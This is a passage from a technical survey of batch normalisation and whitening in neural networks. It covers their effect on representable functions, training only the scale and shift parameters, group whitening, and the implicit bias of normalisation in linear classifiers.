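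No function of a single number could produce the last column, because the input is 2 every time but the output changes. The three batches also produce identical outputs, although their inputs differ. Adding a constant to every input in a batch, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change this network's outputs. With a batch of two different values, BN always gives −1 and 1 before the scale and shift, so only which value is larger matters.

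The settings of γ and β that recover an ordinary network at inference do not do so for every batch in training. To return its inputs unchanged, the BN layer in the example would need β = 1 for the first batch and β = 2 for the second. In large random batches, the mean and variance stay close to those of the whole data set, so the same settings approximately recover the ordinary network.

Qi and colleagues obtain an ordinary function from a network in training mode by fixing one reference mini-batch and using its statistics for every input. This makes each BN layer an affine map again. A network in training therefore behaves like an ordinary network whose scales and shifts change from one mini-batch to the next.

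*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) also warns that this dependence can leak information between training examples. Suppose every training batch contained one cat and one dog. The network could learn to compare the two images instead of recognising each one, which would not help it classify a single image at inference.

Using moving averages instead of the batch statistics during training would remove the dependence on other examples. But *Batch Renormalization* (2017) notes that this would bring back the conflict between gradient steps and normalisation that Ioffe and Szegedy described.

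Whitening depends on the batch even more strongly than BN does. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, normalised one 16-dimensional example together with each of 100 random mini-batches of 64. The example's outputs clustered tightly with BN, spread further with ZCA whitening, and scattered widely with PCA whitening.

### Whitening before and after the weights

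Even with fixed statistics, the effect of whitening on the function class depends on where it takes place. If a layer's inputs x are whitened before the weights W multiply them, the layer computes

WΣ^(−1/2)(x − μ) + b

A linear layer with weights W and bias b, applied to whitened inputs, computes an affine function of the original inputs x. If the input covariance Σ is invertible, we can obtain any weight matrix V on the original inputs by choosing W = VΣ^(1/2) and adjusting b. Whitening the inputs therefore does not change the set of functions the layer can represent.

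Whitening the pre-activations just before a nonlinearity is different. Suppose a layer with weights W receives isotropic inputs x with mean zero. The covariance of the pre-activations Wx is WWᵀ, so ZCA whitening produces

(WWᵀ)^(−1/2)Wx = Qx

where QQᵀ = I. The rows of Q are thus perpendicular to each other and have length 1. BN would only give each row of W length 1, leaving the angles between rows free. If the inputs are not isotropic, the same holds for the unit vectors u of the one-neuron identity, which describe the weights in whitened coordinates.

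In *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, Huang and colleagues recommended the same learned scale γ and shift β per unit for the whitening layer, to remedy the constraint that normalisation puts on a network's capacity. These parameters can restore the means and variances of the pre-activations, but not the correlations between them.

### A function that two whitened units cannot compute

Consider the function

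f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

for two isotropic inputs with mean zero. Its slope changes along two lines, x₁ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, which cross at 45 degrees.

Two batch-normalised units can compute f exactly. Their pre-activations are x₁ and x₁ + x₂, which have variances 1 and 2, so the scales γ = 1 and γ = √2 recover them after standardisation. Both shifts are zero and both outgoing weights are 1.

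With exact whitening, two units cannot compute f. Each ReLU unit changes slope along a single line, so one unit would need its kink on x₁ = 0 and the other on x₁ + x₂ = 0, and these lines meet at 45 degrees. But whitening makes the two weight vectors perpendicular, so their kinks always cross at 90 degrees. The scales and shifts can move these lines but not rotate them.

However, the restriction need not cause a large error. If x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian, two whitened units with zero shifts can still reproduce about 99% of the variance of f. The best directions are close to 30 and −60 degrees from the x₁ axis. One unit points between the two directions that f requires and contributes most of the approximation.

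Exact whitening also limits the width of a layer. If 100 inputs feed 512 units, the pre-activations vary in at most 100 directions, so they cannot all be uncorrelated with variance 1. Layers with more units than inputs are common. ResNet-50, for instance, has layers that map 64 channels to 256 at each image position.

### Removing the restriction with extra units

When a layer has more units than its pre-activations have directions to vary in, whitening can only equalise the variances along the available directions. The outputs may then remain correlated, which gives a way to compute f with a third unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The three pre-activations are

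0.765x₁, 0.541(x₁ + x₂) and 0.348x₁ − 0.841x₂

The covariance matrix of the three units has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0, so ZCA whitening with a pseudo-inverse leaves them unchanged. Scales of about 1.31 and 1.85 turn the first two units into x₁ and x₁ + x₂, whose correlation is still 0.71. The third unit does not contribute directly to the output, but whitening has no effect because this unit evens out the variance across the directions the units span.

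In general, n units with arbitrary weight vectors need at most n − 1 such extra units. We first shrink the n weight vectors until no direction has a variance above 1 across them, then add units that raise the remaining directions to 1. This works for ZCA whitening but not for Cholesky whitening, which decorrelates the units one after another and so would remove the correlation between the first two units even with the third present.

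A network can also avoid the restriction through the constant ε, which whitening layers usually add to each variance before inverting the covariance matrix. If the weights are so small that the pre-activation variances are comparable to ε, the layer whitens only partly. With ε = 0.001, two units with weights below 0.05 and γ = 2 can compute f exactly. The restriction therefore holds strictly only for exact whitening, although it may still apply in practice to a network trained with ordinary weight sizes.

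### Whitening followed by a full matrix

*Whitening and Coloring batch transform for GANs* (Siarohin, Sangineto and Sebe, 2018) removes the restriction without adding units. After whitening, its layer multiplies the features by a full learned matrix Γ and adds β, a step known as colouring. Setting Γ to the square root of the covariance matrix and β to the mean recovers the original pre-activations, just as γ and β do for BN. After ZCA whitening of x₁ and x₁ + x₂, colouring recombines the two whitened features into the sums needed to compute f.

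For 512 features, colouring needs 262,656 parameters for Γ and β, compared with 1,024 for a scale and shift per feature. A layer with colouring can represent no more functions than an ordinary layer, because the weights, the whitening and Γ combine into a single affine map at inference.

Siarohin and colleagues tested the parts separately in a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They changed only the generator and trained it on CIFAR-10. The table gives the Inception Score, which measures image quality and variety (higher is better).

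| Normalisation | Learned step afterwards | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | None | 6.63 |
| Whitening | Scale and shift per feature | 7.00 |
| None | Full matrix | 7.86 |
| Standardisation | Full matrix | 8.34 |
| Whitening | Full matrix | 8.66 |

The published score for the same type of network with ordinary BN was 8.22. The score was much lower when whitening replaced standardisation and each feature kept its own scale and shift, but with the full matrix it rose above 8.22. We would expect this if uncorrelated pre-activations restricted the generator. However, the full matrix also adds parameters and changes how the network trains, and either could contribute to the gain.

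A later comparison by Huang and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations because it also added colouring to BN, where colouring is not needed to recover the function class. They used a different generator, tried 15 training settings for each method, and reported the Inception Score of the setting that did best on a second measure of image quality. Colouring raised the score from 7.24 to 7.32 with BN and from 6.99 to 7.61 with Cholesky whitening. Extra parameters alone would not explain why whitening benefited so much more. Colouring also made training less stable, and Cholesky whitening with colouring was the method most sensitive to the training settings.

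Colouring made little difference in image classifiers when only the first layer was whitened. On CIFAR-10, Siarohin and colleagues measured an error of 6.60% for a 56-layer ResNet with whitening and colouring, and 6.49% with whitening followed by a scale and shift.

### Counting the constraints

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Group Whitening*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a normalisation layer restricts its outputs. They define its constraint number as the number of independent equations that the normalised values must satisfy, before any learned scale and shift. For a mini-batch of m examples with d features, there are md values in total:

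- BN imposes 2d equations, because each feature must have mean 0 and variance 1.
- Batch whitening imposes d equations for the means and d(d + 1)/2 for the variances and covariances, or d(d + 3)/2 in total.

With 256 features and 1,024 examples, BN imposes 512 equations on 262,144 values, while whitening imposes 33,152. For d features, whitening always imposes d(d − 1)/2 more equations than BN, one for each pair of features. A scale and shift per feature can undo the 2d equations for the means and variances, but not the additional ones.

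Huang and colleagues also derive a minimum batch size m by requiring that the equations not outnumber the values. For d features, this gives m ≥ 2 for BN and m ≥ (d + 3)/2 for whitening. The second condition is necessary but not sufficient, because exact whitening of centred features needs at least d + 1 examples. In practice, they recommend at least as many examples as features.

Smaller batches increase the number of equations over a pass through the data, since every batch adds its own. With batches of two, BN allows only the values −1 and 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that this loss of variety helps explain why BN performs badly with very small batches. The loss would affect the network during training, but at inference the stored statistics impose no equations on individual examples. A large constraint number for BN therefore does not mean that the network can represent fewer functions.

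### Group whitening

The layer that Huang and colleagues propose, group whitening (GW), does not use the batch at all. It extends group normalisation (GN), which divides the d features of one example into g groups and standardises the values within each group. GW treats the g groups as the rows of a matrix with d/g columns and carries out these steps for each example:

1. Subtract the mean of each row.
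2. Compute the g × g covariance matrix between the rows.
3. Multiply the centred matrix by the inverse square root of this covariance matrix.
4. Return the values to their original positions, then apply a learned scale and shift to each feature.

Group whitening decorrelates the groups within an example rather than the features over the data, so it does not make the feature covariance Σ the identity. On simulated activations, it improved the condition number of Σ more than group normalisation did, but batch normalisation improved it most. Huang and colleagues conclude that normalising over the batch is better for decorrelating data.

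With g groups, group normalisation (GN) imposes 2g equations on each example, and group whitening (GW) imposes g(g + 3)/2. For 256 features in 16 groups, GN imposes 32 equations on the 256 values and GW imposes 152. Unlike the equations of batch normalisation, these also apply at inference, because the layer computes new statistics for every example. GN and GW therefore remain nonlinear at inference and cannot be folded into the weights.

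### Testing capacity with random labels

Huang and colleagues measured capacity by training networks to fit random labels on images of handwritten digits. These labels have no pattern to learn, so training accuracy measures how well a network can memorise. The researchers began with a linear classifier, where normalisation should do little to help optimisation, and applied GN or GW to its ten class scores. Both reduced training accuracy, and using more groups reduced it further. Adding a learned scale and shift did not change this.

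GN with five groups reduces the classifier's capacity. Each group contains two of the ten class scores, and standardisation turns them into −1 and 1, so five classes always tie for the highest score before any scale and shift. GN with a single group preserves the order of the ten scores, so the classifier can still make every prediction that it could make without normalisation. Any drop in accuracy with a single group must therefore come from training.

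In networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, GN and GW again gave lower training accuracy than no normalisation. In four-layer networks with 1,280 units per layer, they gave higher accuracy unless there were too many groups, and GW's best result was better than GN's. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which normalisation limits what the network can represent but makes a deep network easier to train. They describe these experiments as preliminary because standard theoretical measures of capacity do not directly apply to normalised networks.

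They also varied BN's batch size in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With batches of two or four images, training accuracy was lower than without BN. A more likely cause than the constraint number is that statistics from so few images vary greatly between batches. BN imposes only two equations per channel, while even two images with 32 × 32 positions give a convolutional layer 2,048 values per channel.

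More recent theory suggests that normalising each example reduces capacity only slightly if there is only one group. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer. It shows that, for ReLU and a bounded set of inputs, a normalised network can approximate any given network without normalisation by using one extra unit with RMSNorm or two with layer normalisation. In the worst case, no smaller number is enough.

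The extra RMSNorm unit has a large constant value M and an outgoing weight of zero. It dominates the root mean square, which is then almost the same for every example, so the layer does little more than divide by a constant. If the other values form a vector of norm 5 and M = 100, the normalised values differ from a fixed rescaling by about 0.1%. Layer normalisation needs a second extra unit because it also subtracts the mean. Applying the same construction to each of the g groups in group normalisation (GN) would take 2g extra units, which equals the number of constraints GN imposes per example.

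### Group whitening on large image tasks

Huang and colleagues then tested GW on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When GW replaced every BN layer in ResNet-50, training accuracy fell from 79.0% with 32 groups to 76.0% with 128, much as it had with random labels. The best validation accuracy with GW was 76.3%, with 64 groups, compared with 76.2% for BN. Training with GW took 90% longer than with BN.

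Replacing only some of the BN layers worked better. With GW in the first layer and in one of the three normalisation layers of each block, the additional training time fell to about 23%, and validation accuracy rose for all four networks.

| Network | BN | GW in some layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.23% | 77.72% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.69% | 78.71% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.01% | 78.43% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.29% | 80.43% |

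GW also improved object detection for detectors that started from these networks. On the COCO benchmark, one standard detector built on ResNet-50 reached an average precision of 38.1 with GW, compared with 36.3 with BN, whose statistics were held fixed.

These gains do not show that GW increases capacity. Huang and colleagues attribute them to a balance between easier optimisation, generalisation and the constraints on the features, and accuracy on real labels cannot separate these three effects. The drop in training accuracy with 128 groups is more informative about the constraints, because better generalisation could not have masked it.

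## What can a network learn through its normalisation parameters alone?

A network with frozen random weights can learn a great deal by training only the scales γ and shifts β of its BN layers. With enough random features, it can match any given smaller network under some setting of γ and β, although gradient descent does not reliably find that setting. Trainable weights could absorb γ and β, but when the weights are frozen, the network can represent only the functions it can reach by changing γ and β.

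A single frozen layer can represent few functions. If we absorb the stored statistics into γ and β, a ReLU unit with fixed weights w computes ReLU(γwᵀx + β). Training γ and β can stretch or reverse the unit's response and move the surface where it switches on, but it cannot rotate that surface, because w fixes its direction. Any further flexibility must come from combining layers.

### Training only γ and β

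In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the batch normalisation scales and shifts of convolutional networks, and froze all other parameters, including the output layer, at their initial values. They mainly used ResNets and varied their depth and width. The scales and shifts made up at most 0.64% of the parameters. For ImageNet, the table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five classes the network scores highest.

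| Network | Data set | Number of γ and β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | CIFAR-10 | 1,120 | 48% |
| ResNet-14, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 35,800 | 73% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 8,300 | 69.5% |
| ResNet-866 | CIFAR-10 | 64,700 | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 53,100 | 17% (top-5) |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 105,000 | 25% (top-5) |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet. ResNet-110 reaches 93.3% on CIFAR-10 when all its parameters are trained. For a given number of scales and shifts, adding depth raised accuracy more than adding width.

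Freezing the output layer limits accuracy especially on ImageNet, where that layer has to separate 1,000 classes. ResNet-200 reached 32% top-5 accuracy with only γ and β trained, and training the output layer as well raised the best result to 57%. Training only ResNet-200's output layer gave 2.7%, so training the scales and shifts inside the network was essential.

To test whether any small set of parameters would work as well as γ and β, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead. Accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% on ImageNet. Matching the accuracy of γ and β on CIFAR-10 took 8 random weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones. A channel that applies 3 × 3 filters to 64 input channels has 576 weights, so two of them have little influence on its output, whereas γ rescales the whole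 feature.

In a second comparison, small, fully trained ResNets with about the same number of trainable parameters did up to 5 to 10 points better than large networks in which only γ and β were trained. Training a scale or shift therefore helps more than training a randomly chosen weight in a large frozen network, but somewhat less than training a weight in a small network that can learn its own features.

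Training only the normalisation parameters effectively turned off many of the networks' random features. In ResNet-110, 27% of the scales ended up below 0.01 in magnitude, compared with 4% when all parameters were trained. For ResNet-101, the figures were 33% and 5%. Setting these scales to exactly zero did not change accuracy, so the features they multiplied were not needed. In VGG networks, which have no skip connections, nearly half the scales were this small, and accuracy was 57% to 61%.

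Frankle and colleagues took no special steps to encourage this sparsity, but they used standard weight decay, which pulled every trained parameter, including γ, towards zero. Some of the scales may have shrunk because keeping them large did not reduce the loss.

### How scales can imitate weights

Two frozen layers with trainable scales between them can do what one frozen layer cannot. Ignoring ReLU for the moment, they compute W₂ΓW₁x, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of the hidden units' scales. If hidden unit j has input weights vⱼ and output weights uⱼ, then

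W₂ΓW₁ = γ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + γ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Training the scales therefore sets the coefficients in a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one per hidden unit. A d × d matrix has d² entries, so d² linearly independent matrices are enough to build any target matrix. The table shows four hidden units that copy two inputs or swap them, depending only on the scales.

| Hidden unit | Input weights | Output weights | Scale for copying | Scale for swapping |
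|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

If the input vector has length at most 1, a shift of 2 on every hidden unit keeps every pre-activation nonnegative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Shifts of −8 and −2 on the two outputs then cancel the constants this adds.

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) formalised this construction as a theorem in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*. The target is a fully connected ReLU network with l layers of width d, whose weight matrices do not lengthen any vector. The frozen network has 2l layers with widths alternating between d² and d, and its weights are drawn independently from a continuous, bounded distribution. With probability 1, some choice of γ and β makes the two networks' outputs equal for every input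 of length at most 1.

The main step is to prove that the d² random matrices uⱼvⱼᵀ are linearly independent. If we write each matrix as a column of d² numbers, the columns form a square matrix called a Khatri–Rao product. Its entries are dependent, because each is a product of two weights that also appear in other entries. But its determinant is a polynomial in the weights that is not always zero, so it is nonzero with probability one.

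For d = 64, each target layer needs 4,096 hidden units. This gives about as many trainable scales as the target layer has weights, but also 524,288 frozen random weights, 128 times as many as in the target layer. Giannou and colleagues show that many of these random weights can be zero. If each is nonzero with a probability of order √(log d/d), the result still holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d, provided the depth is at most polynomial in d. The nonzero weights then outnumber the target's by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms.

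Depth can replace width if the network has suitable skip connections. Giannou and colleagues split the d inputs of a target layer into blocks of b and feed each block into a different frozen layer through a random matrix. This takes d/b + 1 layers of width db for each target layer, rounding d/b up. For d = 64, that could mean 9 layers of width 512 (b = 8) or 65 layers of width 64 (b = 1). The skip connections in a ResNet instead carry a layer's whole input forward.

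### Convolutional networks

Burkholz (2024), in *Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs*, extended the construction to convolutional layers and slightly reduced the width it needs. Suppose the target layer has c₀ input channels, c₂ output channels and filters with f positions (f = 9 for a 3 × 3 filter). Two frozen layers replace it, the first with 1 × 1 filters and the second with filters of the target's size. With high probability over the random weights, they can represent any nonzero target layer if the number of channels between them is at least

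c₂c₀f

If the target does not depend on the random weights and each of its output channels has a nonzero weight, c₂c₀f − c₂ + 1 channels are enough. The reduction comes from also using the second layer's scales. For a fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, this gives 4,033 hidden units instead of 4,096. Together with the 64 output scales, that makes 4,097 scales for 4,096 target weights. The extra scale is redundant, because doubling all the scales in one layer and halving them in the other does not change the network's output.

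The method also works for other nonlinearities. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a small γ can keep its inputs in that range and a large scale in the next layer can undo the shrinking. The match is then approximate, but the error can be as small as desired. Since large enough convolutional networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, networks that train only γ and β can too.

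Burkholz also proved a version with L frozen layers and no nonlinearities between them. The network needs at least c₀ channels in every layer and at least c₂c₀f + L channels in total, where c₂ is the number of output channels. For a target with 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters, 100 layers of about 370 channels would be enough, whereas a single hidden layer would need 36,801. The scales of different layers multiply each other, so the equations are no longer linear. Burkholz's experiments test only the two-layer construction.

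The ResNets in the earlier experiments, whose layers have similar widths, fall far short of these requirements. Burkholz suggests that this is why those networks switched features off, since a layer may have enough channels to represent the next layer's outputs if fewer of them are active. Frankle and colleagues also found that many ReLU units were either always on or always off when only γ and β were trained. Units that are always on act linearly, as in the construction, but this does not show that training found a similar solution.

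### Good settings exist, but training may miss them

The theorems concern what a network can represent, and Giannou and colleagues warn that gradient descent may not find the settings they construct. Burkholz's experiments on CIFAR-10 show such a gap between what a network can represent and what it learns in training.

Burkholz trained an ordinary 18-layer ReLU network with 64 channels per layer to 94.12% accuracy. Burkholz then solved the equations for γ and β in wide random networks, which reached average accuracies between 94.0% and 94.12%, depending on the distribution of the random weights. The small drops in accuracy came from numerical error in solving such large systems of equations.

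Burkholz then trained γ and β by gradient descent in a random network large enough to represent a target with 100 channels per layer. By the formula above, this takes about 90,000 channels in each wide layer. Accuracy reached only 90.35%, while ordinary networks of the target's size reach at least 94%. A better setting of γ and β therefore existed, but training did not find it, even with more channels and a longer warm-up. Burkholz suspects that training only γ and β requires a different learning schedule.

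### Using fewer trainable numbers

A network with fewer trainable numbers than the target has independent parameters cannot reproduce every target exactly, but it may still approximate them. Shijun Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, calculated the best possible trade-off for fully connected ReLU networks. In this setting, M trainable numbers determine all P weights and constants of a network through a fixed linear map plus a constant. For functions of d inputs whose slope is bounded, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of order

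(P × min(M, P))^(−1/d)

once M and P exceed certain minimum values. With one input, P = 10,000 and M = 100, that is of order 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁸ if all the parameters are free.

Training γ and β with frozen weights is a special case, because each effective weight is γ times a fixed number. The formula therefore limits how well such networks can do, but they may not reach that limit, since Zhang designs the fixed map instead of drawing it at random. The construction also stores long strings of binary digits in single trainable numbers, which requires exact arithmetic.

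### Scaling and shifting do not require whitening

Giannou and colleagues and Burkholz both treat the means and variances as constants, which they are at inference, so their proofs also apply to any layer that scales and shifts each feature separately.

The proofs also do not require uncorrelated features. The construction needs 4,096 hidden units because each one contributes a different matrix to the sum. With only 64 inputs, the pre-activations of that many units cannot all be uncorrelated.

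Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that, even without normalisation, a network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs by training only its hidden shifts. Their result applies to a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and frozen random weights. Among enough random units, some will closely match the units of a suitable target network, and large negative shifts switch off the rest.

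This proof needs an enormously wide network. Suppose a target unit has ten input weights and one output weight, and each random weight is uniform between −1 and 1. The chance that all 11 of a random unit's weights fall within 0.1 of their targets is about 1 in 100 billion. In practice, far fewer units were enough. Williams and colleagues used one set of random weights with 32,000 hidden units for seven image classification tasks, and learned separate shifts for each task. Accuracy on most tasks was similar to that of fully trained networks of the same size, even though those networks had about 25 million trainable parameters.

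Standardisation may still have helped gradient descent in the deep ResNets that Frankle and colleagues trained, since BN was active throughout training. Frankle and colleagues propose testing the scales and shifts in networks that use weight normalisation instead, which would help to separate their effect from that of standardisation. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) considers the opposite case, where BN standardises features but has no γ or β. Dividing by a large standard deviation then limits how fast the output can change with the input, but a trained γ could reverse this.

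### Tuning pretrained models

Training only the normalisation parameters is also an efficient way to adapt a pretrained model to a new task. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of efficient fine-tuning methods for language models, includes one that updates only the layer normalisation parameters. This method adds no computation at inference because the model keeps the same number of parameters.

The theorems about random networks do not explain why tuning only the normalisation parameters of a pretrained network works. A hidden layer with 1,024 units has 1,024 scales, while a matrix from 1,024 inputs to 1,024 outputs has more than a million entries, so tuning the scales can reach only a small fraction of the possible matrices. But pretrained features are already useful, and a new task may need only modest changes to their strengths. Giannou and colleagues list the pretrained case as an open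 problem.

*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) cites several studies in which tuning only layer normalisation gave competitive or better results. Tan, Pan and colleagues argue in the paper that the changes in γ and β reflect how far the new data differ from the original training data. Their derivation largely assumes this relationship, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

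When γ is tuned on few training examples, it may overfit them. Tan and colleagues therefore multiply the tuned γ by a single correction factor. In simulations with a small network, the best factor improved accuracy in 1,326 of 1,815 cases, by an average of 2.4 percentage points when it did. They chose that factor by looking at the resulting accuracy, so the figure shows the potential gain rather than what a user could expect without knowing the best factor.

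Training only scales and shifts may also be too restrictive. *UP-Person* (2025), which adapts the image-and-text model CLIP to find pictures of people from descriptions, argues that tuning layer normalisation adjusts features only linearly, so it adds a small nonlinear module beside each normalisation layer it adapts. This is true of a single normalisation layer's output, but later nonlinear layers can turn a change of scale or shift into a nonlinear change in the model's output.

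## Does batch normalisation change which functions a network tends to learn?

BN can change which functions a network tends to learn, even though it doesn't change which functions the network can represent. Training adjusts the parameters, and BN changes which parameter values produce each function. A function that needs large weights in an ordinary network may not need them with BN. This matters because weight decay and gradient descent from small initial weights both favour functions that need only small weights. BN provably changes what linear models learn. For deep networks the evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns untrained networks or loose upper bounds.

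### Weight decay on raw and whitened inputs

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½α‖w‖² to the loss, where α sets its strength. For a linear unit with centred inputs, the output is wᵀx. If we whiten the inputs, the same output is vᵀz with v = Σ^(1/2)w, and the penalty applies to

‖v‖² = wᵀΣw

When the inputs to a linear unit are whitened, the squared length of its weight vector equals the variance of its output over the data. Weight decay therefore penalises outputs that vary a lot, whereas on raw inputs it penalises long weight vectors regardless of how much the output varies.

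In least squares on raw inputs, weight decay of strength α keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the weight along an eigenvector of Σ with variance λ, so it removes almost all the weight along directions where the data barely vary. On whitened inputs, it keeps the same fraction, 1/(1 + α), in every direction. Whitening therefore lets the fitted function depend more on low-variance directions.

In the earlier example, two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9 have variance 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). If the target equals the first feature, the correct weights are (1, 0). With α = 0.1, weight decay on the raw inputs keeps 95% of the weight along (1, 1) but only 50% along (1, −1), which gives weights of (0.725, 0.225). On whitened inputs it keeps 91% along both, which gives (0.91, 0) in the original coordinates. The raw and whitened solutions predict 0.95 and 0.91 on the typical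 input (1, 1), but 0.5 and 0.91 on the rare input (1, −1).

### Weight decay with batch normalisation

When BN follows the weights, the output depends only on the direction of w, apart from the effect of ε, so weight decay on w no longer restricts the function. *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites van Laarhoven's earlier finding that weight decay does not regularise a network with BN. Weight decay can still affect training speed, because the direction of w changes faster when w is shorter.

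The scale γ now takes the role of the weights' length. A batch-normalised neuron outputs γuᵀz + β, which has variance γ². Penalising γ² therefore penalises output variance, just as weight decay does when the inputs are whitened. In the two-feature example, a linear unit with BN and weight decay on γ would reach the whitened solution, (0.91, 0).

Luo and colleagues showed that mini-batch noise produces a similar penalty without any explicit weight decay. They analysed a single ReLU unit and averaged its loss over random mini-batches. The result is approximately the loss with exact statistics plus ζγ², where

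ζ = (ρ + 2)I/(8M) + s/(2M)

Here M is the batch size, and ρ measures how heavy-tailed the pre-activations are (zero for a Gaussian). I is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to γ, and s lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the unit's pre-activations. The first term comes from noise in the standard deviation and the second from noise in the mean. The second term is at most 0.016 for a batch of 32 and at most 0.0005 for a batch of 1,024.

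In a deep ReLU network, a penalty on the scales γ restricts the function less. If the next layer also has BN and no skip connection bypasses it, multiplying all of a layer's scales and shifts by the same positive number doesn't change the network's output. The penalty then influences only the relative strengths of the units.

### Equal margins in a linear classifier

BN can change the learned function even without weight decay or mini-batch noise. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, studied a linear classifier with labels y of 1 or −1 and output γwᵀx/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of wᵀx over the training set. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss.

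Many weight vectors may classify all the training examples correctly. Without BN, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. With BN, it converges to a classifier that gives every training example the same margin, ywᵀx/σ.

This is because BN fixes the average squared margin at 1, so the average margin is at most 1 and reaches 1 only if all the margins are equal. Because the logistic loss is convex and decreasing, equal margins give the lowest possible loss for any fixed positive γ. Without BN, gradient descent can keep reducing the loss by lengthening w, and the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient.

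For a small example, let the positive examples be (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the negative examples (−1, 0) and (−3, −2).

| | Maximum margin | Equal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Distance of (1, 0) from the boundary | 1 | 0.71 |
| Distance of (3, 2) from the boundary | 3 | 0.71 |
| Loss with BN and γ = 3 | 0.125 | 0.049 |
| Predicted label of the new input (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

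The equal-margin classifier is also the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data. The maximum-margin classifier is given by the shortest v with yvᵀz ≥ 1 on every data point. On whitened data, ‖v‖² is the average squared output, so it is at least 1, with equality only if yvᵀz = 1 on every data point. In the example, the nearest whitened point is at distance 1 from the equal-margin boundary and 0.45 from the other boundary. In this model, BN therefore leads gradient descent to the same classifier as whitening the data would.

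Cao and colleagues assume that a classifier with equal margins exists, that γ starts at 1, and that the initial weights and the step size are small. They note that such a classifier almost always exists if there are at least as many features as examples. However, centring makes the outputs sum to zero, so equal margins also require equally many examples of each class. A learned shift β could remove this requirement, but their model doesn't include one.

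With BN, the average squared difference between margins shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c log² t) after t steps, where c is a positive constant. If c = 0.1, for example, this bound is about 0.008 after 1,000 steps and 5 × 10⁻⁹ after a million. Without BN, the distance to the maximum-margin classifier shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The rate with BN still depends on the data's covariance Σ, because c is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and falls as the largest eigenvalue rises.

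### When equal margins help

Cao and colleagues extended the result to a convolutional network with a single linear filter, which it applies to each of P patches of an input before adding up the outputs. With BN, gradient descent makes the margins equal across all patches of all examples. They then constructed a task where this helps:

- Each patch is yu plus Gaussian noise, where u is a fixed signal vector and the noise is perpendicular to u.
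- The noise is much stronger than the signal.
- The filter has twice as many weights as there are training examples, and each example has at least four patches.

The equal-margin filter makes no errors on new data, while the error rate of the maximum-margin filter stays above a positive constant however large the problem is. With 100 examples of four patches each, equal margins impose 400 conditions on 200 weights. The only filter that satisfies them all points along u and gives the noise no weight. The maximum-margin filter must satisfy only 100 conditions, one per example, so it can separate the training set using the strong noise.

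This example depends on the noise having no component along u. If the noise had one, no filter would give all 400 patches the same margin, and the theorem would not apply.

In their second example, most inputs contain a strong signal, but a fraction n^(−3/4), where n is the number of training examples, contain only a weak signal and noise that resembles the strong signal. The maximum-margin classifier's error rate on new inputs is at least a quarter of this fraction. With n = 10,000, the rare inputs make up 0.1% of the data, so the error rate is at least 0.025%. The equal-margin classifier's error rate is at most n^(−10). Equal margins strengthen the classifier's response to the weak signal because examples that contain it must have the same normalised distance from the boundary as all the others.

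Cao and colleagues point out that it would be just as easy to construct tasks where the maximum margin does better. In the linear model, least-squares regression on the labels also produces equal margins without BN. They present equal margins across patches as BN's distinctive effect.

### Region boundaries move towards the data

A network with ReLU or a similar nonlinearity divides its input space into regions and computes a different affine function in each. The boundaries between regions lie where some unit's pre-activation is zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, showed that BN moves these boundaries towards the data, even when the weights are random.

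For a single unit with β = 0, the boundary is the flat surface wᵀx = μ, where μ is the mean of the pre-activations. The average squared distance from the data to any parallel surface wᵀx = c is

(σ² + (μ − c)²)/‖w‖²

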